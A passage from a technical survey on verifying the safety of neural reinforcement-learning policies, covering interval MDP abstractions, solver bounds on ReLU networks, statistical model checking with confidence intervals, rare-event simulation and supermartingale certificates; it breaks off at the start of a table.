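Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps, and take a state s that lies in part Rⱼ. The maximum in the recursion is over all parts and all allowed distributions. One of the options is therefore part Rⱼ with the policy's real action probabilities at s, which lie within the limits and add up to 1. The maximum is at least as large as the value of this option, so

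V(R, k) ≥ Σₐ π(a | s) · V(Ê(Rⱼ, a), k − 1) ≥ Σₐ π(a | s) · p(E(s, a), k − 1) = p(s, k).

The second inequality uses the induction hypothesis and the fact that E(s, a) lies in Ê(Rⱼ, a). If R contains a failure state, V(R, k) is 1, so the bound holds trivially.

The printed proof instead gives every transition its upper limit at once, but these limits can add up to more than 1. Using the policy's real probabilities, as above, fixes this, so the theorem still holds.

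The theorem gives no lower bound. Bacci and Parker point out that even the more favourable reading of the intervals, which minimises over the probabilities but still maximises over the parts, may exceed the true failure probability. A high V can therefore mean that the policy is dangerous or that the regions are too coarse.

### Bounding the network's action probabilities

The limits L and U must hold for infinitely many states, so sampling the network is not enough. Bacci and Parker describe the network with linear constraints and use an optimisation program to search the whole region.

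The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let y be the input to a unit, z its output, b a switch that is either 0 or 1, and M a constant larger than any value that can occur in the network. The constraints

0 ≤ z − y ≤ M · b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − b)

describe the unit exactly. If b = 0, they force z = y, which is possible only if y is not negative. If b = 1, they force z = 0, which is possible only if y is not positive. An optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers exist for it. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units needs 128 switches, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but larger networks quickly become too slow.

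The network's final layer gives one score, or logit, per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(zₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

Softmax is not linear, so the solver can't maximise the probability directly. It finds the lowest and highest value of each logit over the region instead, which takes two programs per action. The probability of an action rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises. Its upper limit therefore combines the highest logit for the action in question with the lowest logits for all the others:

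U(a) = exp(highₐ) / (exp(highₐ) + Σᵢ≠ₐ exp(lowᵢ)).

The formula for the lower limit is the same, with "high" and "low" swapped. The upper-limit formula printed in the paper has "1 − lowᵢ" where the one here has "lowᵢ". The paper's version appears to be a misprint, because it would sometimes give an upper limit below the true probability.

Suppose a policy has a risky and a safe action. Over some region, the risky action's logit lies between 0 and 0.4 and the safe action's between 1.79 and 2.20. The formula gives the risky action a probability between about 0.1 and 0.2. But the two logits might rise and fall together, with both lowest in one corner of the region and highest in another. The probability of the risky action would then be about 0.14 in both corners. The calculation bounds each logit separately and doesn't account for this, so the range may be wider than necessary even if the solver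 is exact.

### Shapes and splits

The shape of the regions also affects how loose the bound is. Bacci and Parker describe regions with template polyhedra, whose sides may face only in directions fixed in advance. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, the regions are rectangles. Adding the diagonal directions gives octagons, and other directions can follow the lines along which the policy changes its behaviour. A falling ball's height and speed are closely related, for example, so a rectangle around its possible states has corners that the ball never visits. If a corner overlaps the failure states, the bound rises even though the ball never reaches the overlap.

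Smaller regions have narrower probability ranges, but there are more of them to process. Bacci and Parker split each region until every action's range is narrower than a limit φ. To decide where to cut, they query the policy at 1,000 random points in the region. For each allowed direction, they look for the cut that best separates the points where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard score for how well probabilities match a two-way classification. They then use the cut with the best score. The random points only determine where to cut, and the solver still has to confirm the final ranges, so an unlucky sample can slow the analysis but can't make the bound wrong.

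Splitting the starting region can tighten the bound for part of it. Suppose the risky action always causes a failure, and the policy chooses it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 at each of two steps. In the worst case, the system survives each step with probability 0.8, so the failure probability is at most 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If a split isolates a part of the region where the probability of choosing the risky action at the first step is between 0.1 and 0.12, the bound for runs that start there falls to 1 − 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.296. The bound for the other part stays at 0.36 if the first-step probability there can still reach 0.2.

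### The 2022 experiments

Bacci and Parker trained stochastic policies for three tasks. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, adaptive cruise control, a car must not run into the one ahead. The third is an inverted pendulum with three possible actions. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 32 units for the ball task and 64 for the other two. The table shows selected results. "Merging" means the program saved time by absorbing a new region into an earlier one that already contained it.

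| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Merging | Bound | Abstract states | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting speeds | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.0 | 411 | 1 |
| Ball, many starting speeds | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 |
| Ball, many starting speeds | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0.0 | 6,273 | 33 |
| Ball, many starting speeds | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 23,337 | 91 |
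| Cruise control | 7 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 3,776 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 3,063 | 30 |
| Cruise control | 7 | general | 0.33 | yes | 0.47 | 9,234 | 70 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 14,726 | 71 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 16,695 | 69 |

The ball results show that a single bound can be misleading. With rectangles and merging, the bound on the failure probability was 0.63, which would suggest a very poor policy. With octagons it was 0, so the policy never fails within 20 steps from any of the starting points, and the 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction. According to Bacci and Parker, the rectangles grew until they contained most of the states the ball visits and then overlapped the failure states.

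For cruise control, the upper bound on the failure probability ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings. All of these bounds are valid, so the lowest is the most useful. But even 0.031 is too high to prove a requirement of at most 0.01, and the experiments don't show whether the policy would meet it. More flexible shapes did not always lower the bound. General polyhedra, whose directions Bacci and Parker chose to match the policy, gave higher bounds than octagons, possibly because the polyhedra grouped large areas together.

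The program spent most of its time building the interval MDP rather than solving it. The horizons of 6, 7 and 20 steps were typically the longest it could handle within three hours. For the pendulum, it ran out of time with smaller values of φ and with other shapes.

### Why bounds loosen with the horizon

The bound gets looser with each additional step. In the example of the risky action, the failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.2 after one step, a gap of 0.1. It is between 0.19 and 0.36 after two steps, and between 0.52 and 0.79 after seven, a gap of 0.27. The worst case uses the highest probability at every step, although a real run may never pass through the states where the probability is that high.

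The bounds are also loose because an abstract state records only the region, not the position inside it. In the corridor, suppose a checker groups the middle cells into three fixed regions, cells 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. The robot can slip from the first region into the second only from cell 3. In the worst case, the robot is therefore in cell 3 at every step until it leaves the region, even if it has just moved towards the goal. The same happens in the other two regions, so any three slips are enough to reach the hazard. In reality, a robot that starts in cell 3 has to slip seven more times than it moves forward to get there.

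| Horizon | True hazard probability from cell 3 | Bound for cells 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0.0005 | 0.429 |
| 10 steps | 0.0012 | 0.701 |
| 20 steps | 0.0045 | 0.982 |
| No limit | 0.0068 | 1 |

Cell 3 is the most dangerous of the three starting cells, so the middle column gives the lowest valid bound for the region. With one region per cell, the bound would equal the true probability. With three cells per region, it is nearly a thousand times too high after seven steps and is uninformative without a step limit. Proofs for unlimited horizons therefore often use the supermartingale certificates described in a later section.

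The regions in Bacci and Parker's methods move with the system instead of staying on a fixed grid, which avoids some of this loss. Merging regions reintroduces it by replacing a small region with a larger one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the same problem in non-probabilistic methods that compute which states a neural controller can reach. In these methods, the over-estimate grows with the horizon, and splitting the regions to reduce it takes more computation.

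### Continuous noise

The methods so far assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes. But a gust of wind can have any strength, so a single step may lead to infinitely many states. Most methods for such systems divide the state space into a fixed grid of regions and compute the lowest and highest probability of moving from each region to every other.

Suppose the robot's position in the corridor is a real number. At each step it tries to move one metre towards the goal, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one metre shifts where it lands. From 3 metres, it lands between 4 and 5 metres with probability 0.021, and from 4 metres with probability 0.136. The interval for moving from the region between 3 and 4 metres to the region between 4 and 5 is therefore 0.021 to 0.136. Cutting the first region in half gives two narrower intervals, 0.021 to 0.061 and 0.061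 to 0.136.

With a neural policy, the action also varies within the region, so the calculation has to include the network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a robot with linear motion and normally distributed noise. For each pair of regions, they pick a probability q and use a solver to check whether the network's action at any point in the first region could lead to the second with probability q or more. If the solver proves that no such point exists, q is a valid upper limit. They repeat the search with other values of q to lower the limit.

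These upper limits can add up to far more than 1 because each comes from a different worst-case point. Two distant regions might each have a limit of 0.9, although no single point is likely to lead to both. Sun and colleagues reduce this excess by merging such regions into one target. If every point likely to lead to one region has at most a 0.05 chance of leading to the other, the limit for the pair is 0.95 instead of 1.8.

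Ordinary interval MDPs also allow behaviour that the real system can't produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions in which one fifth of the possible noise values always push the system into region 5 or region 6. The probability of landing in one of the two is therefore at least 0.2. But neither region is guaranteed on its own, so each has a lower limit of 0, and the interval MDP allows both probabilities to be 0 at once. If these regions were the goal, the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal in one step would be 0 instead of 0.2. Gracia and Lahijanian propose a model that keeps the lower limit of 0.2 for the two regions together, so the worst case determines only which of the two the system enters. They prove that this model gives tighter bounds than an interval MDP built on the same regions. Solving it does not require linear programming.

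*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) models the environment with a learned neural network whose weights are uncertain. It computes sound lower bounds on the reach-avoid probability of a policy, which can be a lookup table or a second neural network, and also searches for policies with the highest provable probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses interval MDPs for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and tests the method on a car that has to climb a hill. The intervals also help when conditions differ from those the model assumed, a problem covered in a later section.

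### How many dimensions current methods can handle

A grid with eight slices per variable has 64 regions for two variables, 4,096 for four and about 2.1 million for seven. An ordinary interval MDP may need an interval for every pair of regions, or about 4.4 trillion intervals for seven variables. Memory is therefore often the first limit these methods reach.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) reduces memory use by storing probability intervals for each variable separately. If the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of landing in a region is the product of one probability per variable. With seven variables and eight slices each, the method needs about 56 intervals per starting region instead of 2.1 million. For a seven-dimensional linear system, it used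 about 30,000 times less memory than IMPaCT, a tool that builds ordinary interval MDPs. It also proved that the system stays safe with probability above 0.95, while existing methods gave only trivial bounds. The default horizon in these experiments was ten steps.

The largest case in these studies had seven dimensions, but the system was linear and had no actions to choose from, so there was no policy to analyse. The largest nonlinear example was a cartpole with four variables and 192,000 regions. A neural network described the cart's motion, but the method computed its own policy instead of checking a trained one.

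Mathiesen and colleagues also found that a longer horizon can tighten the bounds. In a car-parking task, the gap between the lower and upper bounds widened as the horizon grew, then narrowed. This is plausible for tasks that end, since a car that has parked or crashed adds no further uncertainty.

More recent methods can work without a known environment model. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the intervals from recorded transitions, again one variable at a time. The method requires a known Lipschitz constant for each variable, which limits how fast its next value can change as the current state changes, so that data from one point also constrain nearby points. In tests on five systems with up to four dimensions, it used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP built from data and raised the guaranteed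 probability of success by up to 25 percentage points.

A guarantee from data involves two probabilities. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for the same kind of problem, explains that all the intervals are correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99 per cent. If they are, the computed value is a lower bound on the probability of success. The tool counts any run that leaves the modelled area as a failure. The Lipschitz constants can also add slack. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that they may enlarge the set of possible next states enough to include transitions that never occurred in the data.

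Software for solving interval MDPs is now widely available, including PRISM, Storm and IntervalMDP.jl, a package by Mathiesen and colleagues. Far fewer tools build an interval MDP from a trained network. Most of the recent work computes a new policy from the regions instead of checking an existing one. The table of tools in Marzari and colleagues' survey of policy verification includes none based on interval MDPs.

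This shift is understandable because, once the interval MDP exists, robust value iteration can find a policy with the highest guaranteed probability, and prove that guarantee, with little extra computation. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) gives lower and upper bounds for any policy that picks its actions region by region. A trained network's action can change within a region, so it does not fit this form and still needs the network analysis that Bacci and Parker or Sun and colleagues carry out. The 2020 cartpole network that Bacci and Parker checked had four input variables, and its proof covered seven steps.

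## Estimating the probability by simulating the policy

Simulation deals only with the states that sampled runs visit, so it does not require a full list of states or a bound for every region. A program starts the model in its initial state, uses the network to choose an action, samples the next state from the model's probabilities, and repeats these steps until the run succeeds or fails. After many runs, the share that failed is an estimate of the failure probability. Researchers call this statistical model checking when the estimate comes with a stated error and confidence.

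Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied the method to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. (Timo Gros is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) The network serves as an oracle that resolves every choice in the MDP, and the program never inspects the network's weights. The program stores the current state and a running count but no list of states, so its memory use does not grow with the state space. The number of runs depends on the error and confidence the user asks for, not on the size of the network or the number of states. However, a larger network takes longer to evaluate, and a larger environment may make each run longer.

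The group built the method into modes, an existing statistical model checker. If the network picks an action that the model does not allow, the run stays in its current state and never reaches the goal. COOL-MC would substitute another action, so the two tools can give different probabilities for the same network.

### The Racetrack experiments

The test problem was Racetrack, in which a car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line and must not hit a wall. At each step the policy changes the car's velocity by at most one unit along each axis, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action has no effect. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Training gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing.

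For each cell of a map, the group estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and coloured the map with the results. On one of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 for the network with the best training reward. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large parts of the track, although those networks also had the best training reward for their maps.

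The maps also showed faults that were not apparent from the training reward. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, while the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began training on the start line happened to reach the goal by the lower route first, then kept to that route and never learned to drive the upper half. Starting the training runs at random points gave much more robust policies.

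In a stress test, the group raised the chance of a failed action from 0.2 to 0.5 and compared the network with the best possible policy, which they computed by exhaustive checking. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line. As with Frozen Lake, the comparison separates the network's mistakes from the risk no policy can avoid.

Later experiments enlarged one track until its MDP had almost 150 million states, far more than any chain that COOL-MC checked in 2022. The number of runs per cell barely changed as the track grew, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the track's size because the car had further to drive. The number of runs depended more on the policy's quality. Poor policies crash almost every time and good ones almost never, so a few runs are enough for either, while policies in between took the most. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the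 whole study used 158,377 hours of processing time, or about 18 years on one machine.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the share of n independent runs that fail. Score each run as X = 1 if it fails and X = 0 if not. For any positive number λ, a standard inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · (E[e^(λ(X − p))])ⁿ,

where E stands for the average over all possible runs. For any quantity that lies between 0 and 1, this average is at most e^(λ²/8). Choosing λ = 4ε then makes the right-hand side e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low by ε or more, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

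n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Okamoto bound, after the statistician who proved it in 1959. It is also known as Hoeffding's bound. The table compares it at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) with two other rules.

| Rule | Runs for an error of 0.01 | Runs for an error of 0.001 | Guaranteed? |
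|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto bound | 18,445 | 1,844,440 | yes |
| Clopper-Pearson interval, worst case | 9,701 | about 961,000 | yes |
| Normal approximation, assuming p ≈ 0.0068 | about 260 | about 26,000 | no |

Dividing the error ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred. The number of runs grows much more slowly with confidence, so reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the first figure in the table only from 18,445 to about 72,500.

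The Okamoto bound can also waste information. In the corridor, about 126 of 18,445 runs should end in the hazard. The bound then places the probability between 0 and 0.0168, which does not show whether it is below 0.01. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the count itself. Its upper end is the value of p at which 126 or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which 126 or more would. This interval extends from about 0.0057 to 0.0081, so the same runs show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the robot meets a limit of 0.01. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval and advise against using the Okamoto bound for probabilities.

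The normal approximation is the textbook formula p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It needs far fewer runs for the corridor, but only if one knows in advance that p is small, and its true confidence can be well below 95 per cent. For example, if the corridor is simulated 100 times, the probability that no run reaches the hazard is 0.50. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that p is exactly 0.

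This happens in practice. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues present *PyDSMC*, a tool that offers both kinds of interval and uses the textbook kind by default. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid with moving obstacles. The tool reported a collision probability of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0, and counted the requested precision as reached after 1,000 runs. The exact interval for 1,000 runs without a collision is 0 to 0.0037.

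### When to stop sampling

Recomputing the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough breaks the guarantee, even if each single interval is exact. Many tools do this. The width of the interval depends on the estimate, so the procedure tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate towards 0 or 1. With the textbook formula in the corridor, the interval has zero width until the first collision, so the procedure could stop almost at once.

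Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. For a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools used a method with a proven guarantee. When the user specified the error and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten did. An earlier version of the tool modes used a rule that appears reliable in tests, but nobody has proved that it is reliable for all probabilities.

The simplest sound procedure is to calculate the number of runs in advance for the worst case, p = 1/2. A two-step procedure needs fewer runs when failures are rare. It uses part of δ for a rough first interval, then calculates the number of remaining runs from the value in that interval closest to 1/2. In the corridor, 20,000 runs at 99 per cent confidence would usually show that p is below 0.01. With the remaining 4 per cent of error allowance, about 43,000 fresh runs are then enough for an error of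 0.001. The total of 63,000 is more than the 26,000 of the normal approximation, but the two-step procedure has a guarantee and needs far fewer runs than the 961,000 for the worst case.

If the user only wants to know whether p is above or below a threshold, the sequential probability ratio test can stop after any run. Its guarantee holds because the user accepts either answer when p is within a small margin of the threshold.

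### Runs that may never end

A bounded horizon is easy to simulate, since the program stops after the last step. With no step limit, the program must detect when a run can no longer reach the target. Suppose a policy walks in cells 1 to 5 of the corridor and waits in cell 6. A run that slips to cell 6 stays there forever, but an observer can't tell from the simulated states alone whether it is stuck or just delayed.

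In general, the program has to detect when a run has entered a group of states that it can never leave. Budde and colleagues note that it can do so statistically, given a lower bound on the model's transition probabilities. It then has to store the states it has visited, which may be all the states in the model, and this gives up the main advantage of simulation. The test can also be wrong, so it uses up part of δ. Most tools instead assume that every run ends in a single final state that is easy to detect, which is true for the walking robot.

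The Racetrack experiments cut runs off after 10,000 steps, so simulation estimates the probability of failing within 10,000 steps instead of the probability of ever failing. The second probability is at least as large as the first, and exceeds it by at most the probability that a run is still unfinished at the cut-off. The fraction of unfinished runs estimates this maximum difference, so if only a small fraction are unfinished, the two probabilities are close.

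Average rewards are even harder to estimate, because one very rare run can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook confidence interval on a process whose average depends on a large reward that few runs receive. With 500 runs, the 95 per cent interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time.

### Rare failures

If n runs all succeed, we can rule out, with confidence 1 − δ, any failure probability p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Showing that failure is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one run fails. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent of its value takes almost 400 million runs.

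Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. Each run gets a weight, which is its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one. In the corridor, one can swap the two probabilities so that "walk" slips with probability 2/3 and advances with probability 1/3. Each slip then halves the weight and each advance doubles it. A run from cell 3 to the hazard has exactly seven more slips than advances, so its weight is always (1/2)⁷ = 1/128. With the swapped probabilities, 896/1023 of the runs reach the hazard, and

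896/1023 × 1/128 = 7/1023,

which is the correct value. Each run now scores either 0 or 1/128 instead of 0 or 1. Hoeffding's bound depends on the square of this range, so the 1.84 million runs for an error of 0.001 shrink to 113, with the same guarantee.

The corridor is easier than most real problems because it has only one kind of unfavorable random event and every failing run needs the same excess of these events, so all failing runs have the same weight. In a larger system, failing runs have different weights, and a poor choice of altered probabilities can make the estimate depend mostly on a few runs with very large weights. The choice is harder for a neural policy because we may not know in advance which situations make it fail. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a simulator may not provide access to.

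Splitting keeps the original probabilities and divides the path to failure into stages. In the corridor, the stages could end at cells 5, 7 and 10. From cell 3, the robot reaches cell 5 before the goal with probability 7/31. From cell 5 it reaches cell 7 with probability 31/127, and from cell 7 it reaches the hazard with probability 127/1023. The product is again 7/1023, but each factor is above 0.12 and takes far fewer runs to estimate. The program saves the state of each run that completes a stage and starts several new runs from that state. This works with any simulator that can save and restore its state, provided the user can define what counts as closer to failure. *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* adapts splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a network violate a requirement, but it covers single outputs rather than whole runs.

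### Simulators without a formal model

Mazouni and colleagues point out that deep statistical model checking, as first published, needed a formal model that a program could run. MoGym, a 2022 toolbox from the same circle of researchers, made such models available for training. Its developers trained a Racetrack policy, saved it every 1,000 training runs and checked each version. After the average reward had levelled off, some versions reached the goal almost as often as the best possible policy, but others reached it only about 20 per cent of the time. The best version reached the goal with a probability of 0.973, compared with 0.9999 for the best possible policy.

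On a second task, driving through a city with traffic lights, they estimated the best version's probability at 0.8657, slightly above the optimum of 0.8645. No policy can beat the optimum, so the excess is sampling error, and it is within their margin of 0.01. Choosing the highest of many estimates makes such errors more likely, because it favours versions that had lucky runs. Estimating the chosen version's probability from fresh runs removes this bias.

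PyDSMC doesn't need a formal model. It works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, the usual programming interface for reinforcement learning, including Atari games and simulated walking robots. Gros and colleagues used it to compare training curves, which plot the average reward during training, with separate test runs of the same policies. On the benchmarks they show, the curves mostly lay outside the confidence intervals from the tests, and the policy often performed best at a different time from the one the curve suggested. One reason is that the policy takes exploratory actions during training, and another is that it keeps changing while the average accumulates. The researchers found some accurate curves, but only after looking for them.

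Checking several properties together can also explain a poor result. The agent on the grid with moving obstacles reached its goal in only 49 per cent of runs, but it never collided and its runs were long on average. Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses such checks to steer training. At regular intervals, the program estimates the probability of success from one representative state in each region, such as each cell of the racetrack. It then starts more training runs in regions where this probability is low, or reuses the experience from those regions more often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) extends this to states that the agent discovers during training. It gives priority to states where the policy does much worse than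 the best result seen nearby, because the agent can learn little from a state where every policy fails. On one Racetrack map, the resulting policy reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for ordinary deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which also restarts training from promising states but does not measure success there.

### One start state and a chance of error

A simulation estimate may be wrong, and it holds only for one start state or one distribution of start states. An exact check gives the probability for every state in the chain at once, and an interval method covers a whole region. If the corridor robot starts in a random cell from 1 to 9, its average hazard probability is 0.11, but the probability is 0.007 from cell 3 and 0.5 from cell 9.

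One can estimate each start state separately, as in the Racetrack maps, but the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than the stated margin grows with the number of states. On a grid of 990 cells with δ = 0.05 for each, up to about 50 estimates could be off by that much. Dividing δ by 990 keeps all the estimates within the margin with probability 0.95. By the Okamoto bound, this takes about 53,000 runs per cell instead of 18,445. With real-valued positions, separate estimates don't cover the positions between the chosen start states, and neither do separate exact checks.

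Rare failures are a more serious limit on simulation than the chance of a wrong answer, δ, because estimating their probability takes many runs whatever the value of δ. Reducing δ takes relatively few extra runs, and a δ of one in a million is probably smaller than the chance of a mistake in the environment model.

Defenders of simulation reply that the other methods often give no answer. Exact checking runs out of memory on large models, and the interval proofs for neural policies covered at most 20 steps. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zarei, Wang and Pajic, uses simulation because exhaustive search does not scale to realistic systems with neural controllers. For a requirement such as "at most 1 crash in 100", a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of runs are usually enough to decide whether the policy meets it. For a limit of 1 in a billion,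 plain simulation would need 3 billion runs without a failure.

### Choices the policy does not make

Simulation also needs a rule for every choice in the model, including any that the policy does not make. For example, another driver might turn left or right, and the designer may not want to assume a probability for either. MoGym picks among such options at random with equal probability and warns the user. The result is then an average over these random choices, and a driver who chooses differently, through hostility or bad luck, could be much more dangerous.

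Lightweight strategy sampling looks for bad cases by trying many fixed ways of making these choices, called strategies. It represents each strategy by a single 32-bit number, because a table would need an entry for every state. When a run reaches a state with k options, the program passes this number and a description of the state through a hash function, which turns them into a scrambled but repeatable number. It then divides the result by k and uses the remainder to pick an option. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state.

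*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find good trade-offs between several goals. The method divides δ among all the strategies tried, so that all the intervals are correct at once with the stated confidence. Promising strategies get more runs, and a final round of fresh runs removes the bias from selecting strategies that did well by chance.

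The guarantee gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If a sampled strategy causes a crash with probability at least 0.2, the worst case is at least 0.2, but a dangerous strategy may still exist when all the sampled ones look safe. Suppose an outsider decides in each cell of the corridor whether the robot walks or waits. There are 512 strategies, and the robot can reach the hazard only under the one in 128 that let it walk in all of cells 3 to 9. A sample of 100 random strategies misses all of these with probability 0.46, and every estimate is then 0. Each additional cell between the start and the hazard halves the share of dangerous strategies.

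D'Argenio and colleagues tested their method on 40 problems, the largest with an estimated 2.7 billion states. Most took seconds, including many on which exhaustive tools timed out after an hour. Each experiment tried fewer than 10,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion strategies that a 32-bit number can represent. The results were nearly optimal on some problems, but on one with 40.6 million states, the worst point on the trade-off curve they found was off by a factor of at least 43.

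## Supermartingale certificates for reaching a goal and avoiding danger

Simulation always leaves a chance that the estimate is wrong, and the interval bounds for neural policies covered at most 20 steps. A supermartingale certificate has neither limit. It is a function V that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. If V is small where runs start, large in the unsafe region, and decreases on average at each step, a run is unlikely ever to reach the unsafe region. Checking these conditions requires looking only one step ahead from each state, but the result holds for runs of any length. Any method can be used to find V, as long as V passes the check.

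*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate of this kind for reach-avoid probabilities and a procedure that trains V as a neural network. In its model, the state x is a list of real numbers, a deterministic policy π picks the action, and the next state is f(x, π(x), ω), where ω is random noise from a known distribution. Both f and π must have a Lipschitz constant. This condition rules out policies that jump between separate actions when the state crosses a boundary, but a policy that outputs a force or a steering angle can meet it.

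### The four conditions

Suppose we want to prove that the reach-avoid probability is at least p, for some p below 1. A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale if it meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the average of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε in every state x that lies outside the goal and has V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

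For p = 0.99 the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 100, so V has to be at least a hundred times as high in the unsafe region as at the start. (The printed version of the fourth condition also includes states where V equals the threshold, but the proof does not use them.)

The method can't prove p = 1 if there is an unsafe region, because the threshold would be infinite. Without an unsafe region, the third condition disappears, and the run reaches the goal with probability 1 if V falls by ε on average everywhere outside the goal. Such functions are known as ranking supermartingales. Computer scientists already used them to prove that randomised programs finish.

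### Why the conditions prove the probability

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose next value, given everything so far, is on average no higher than the current one. An example is a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game.

Let Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, … be the values of V along a run from an initial state x₀, with two changes. If the run reaches the goal, the value is set to 0 from then on. If V reaches 1/(1 − p) first, the value is frozen at 1/(1 − p). Until one of these events happens, the fourth condition makes the expected value fall by at least ε per step, and the two changes can only lower it further. Afterwards the value is constant. The sequence is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or lower.

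The proof now uses the maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales. For any positive number λ,

P(Y ever reaches λ) ≤ Y₀ / λ.

We can prove this by stopping the sequence when it first reaches λ, or after n steps if it has not reached λ by then. The average value at that moment is at most Y₀, because no stopping rule with a time limit can raise a supermartingale's average above its starting value. The stopped value is at least λ on runs that reached λ and at least 0 on the others, so λ times the probability of reaching λ within n steps is at most Y₀. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a step limit.

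With Y₀ ≤ 1 and λ = 1/(1 − p), the probability of ever reaching the threshold is at most 1 − p. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't borrow and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 euros. Every unsafe state has a value at or above the threshold, so the run enters the unsafe region before reaching the goal with probability at most 1 − p.

We still need to show that the run eventually reaches the goal or the threshold. The average falls by at least ε at each step before the sequence stops changing, and it can't fall below 0, so the average number of steps until then is at most V(x₀)/ε. Since this is finite, the run reaches either the goal or the threshold with probability 1. It therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

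If the robot waits in cell 3 forever, V never changes along its run. The maximal inequality still limits the risk of entering the hazard, but without a strict decrease there is no proof that the robot reaches the goal. Dropping the goal and setting ε to 0 gives a certificate for safety alone, which control theorists call a stochastic barrier function. Here ε must be 0 because a nonnegative function can't decrease by a fixed positive amount forever.

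### A certificate for the corridor

For the walking robot, try V(x) = bˣ⁻³ with some base b above 1. V is positive everywhere and equals 1 in the start cell. A step to the left divides V by b and a step to the right multiplies it by b, so the average after one step is

V(x) · (2/(3b) + b/3).

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when b² − 3b + 2 < 0, that is, when 1 < b < 2. V equals b⁷ in the hazard cell, so the certificate proves p = 1 − 1/b⁷.

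| Base b | Average after one step | V in the hazard cell | Proved reach-avoid probability |
|---|---|---|---|
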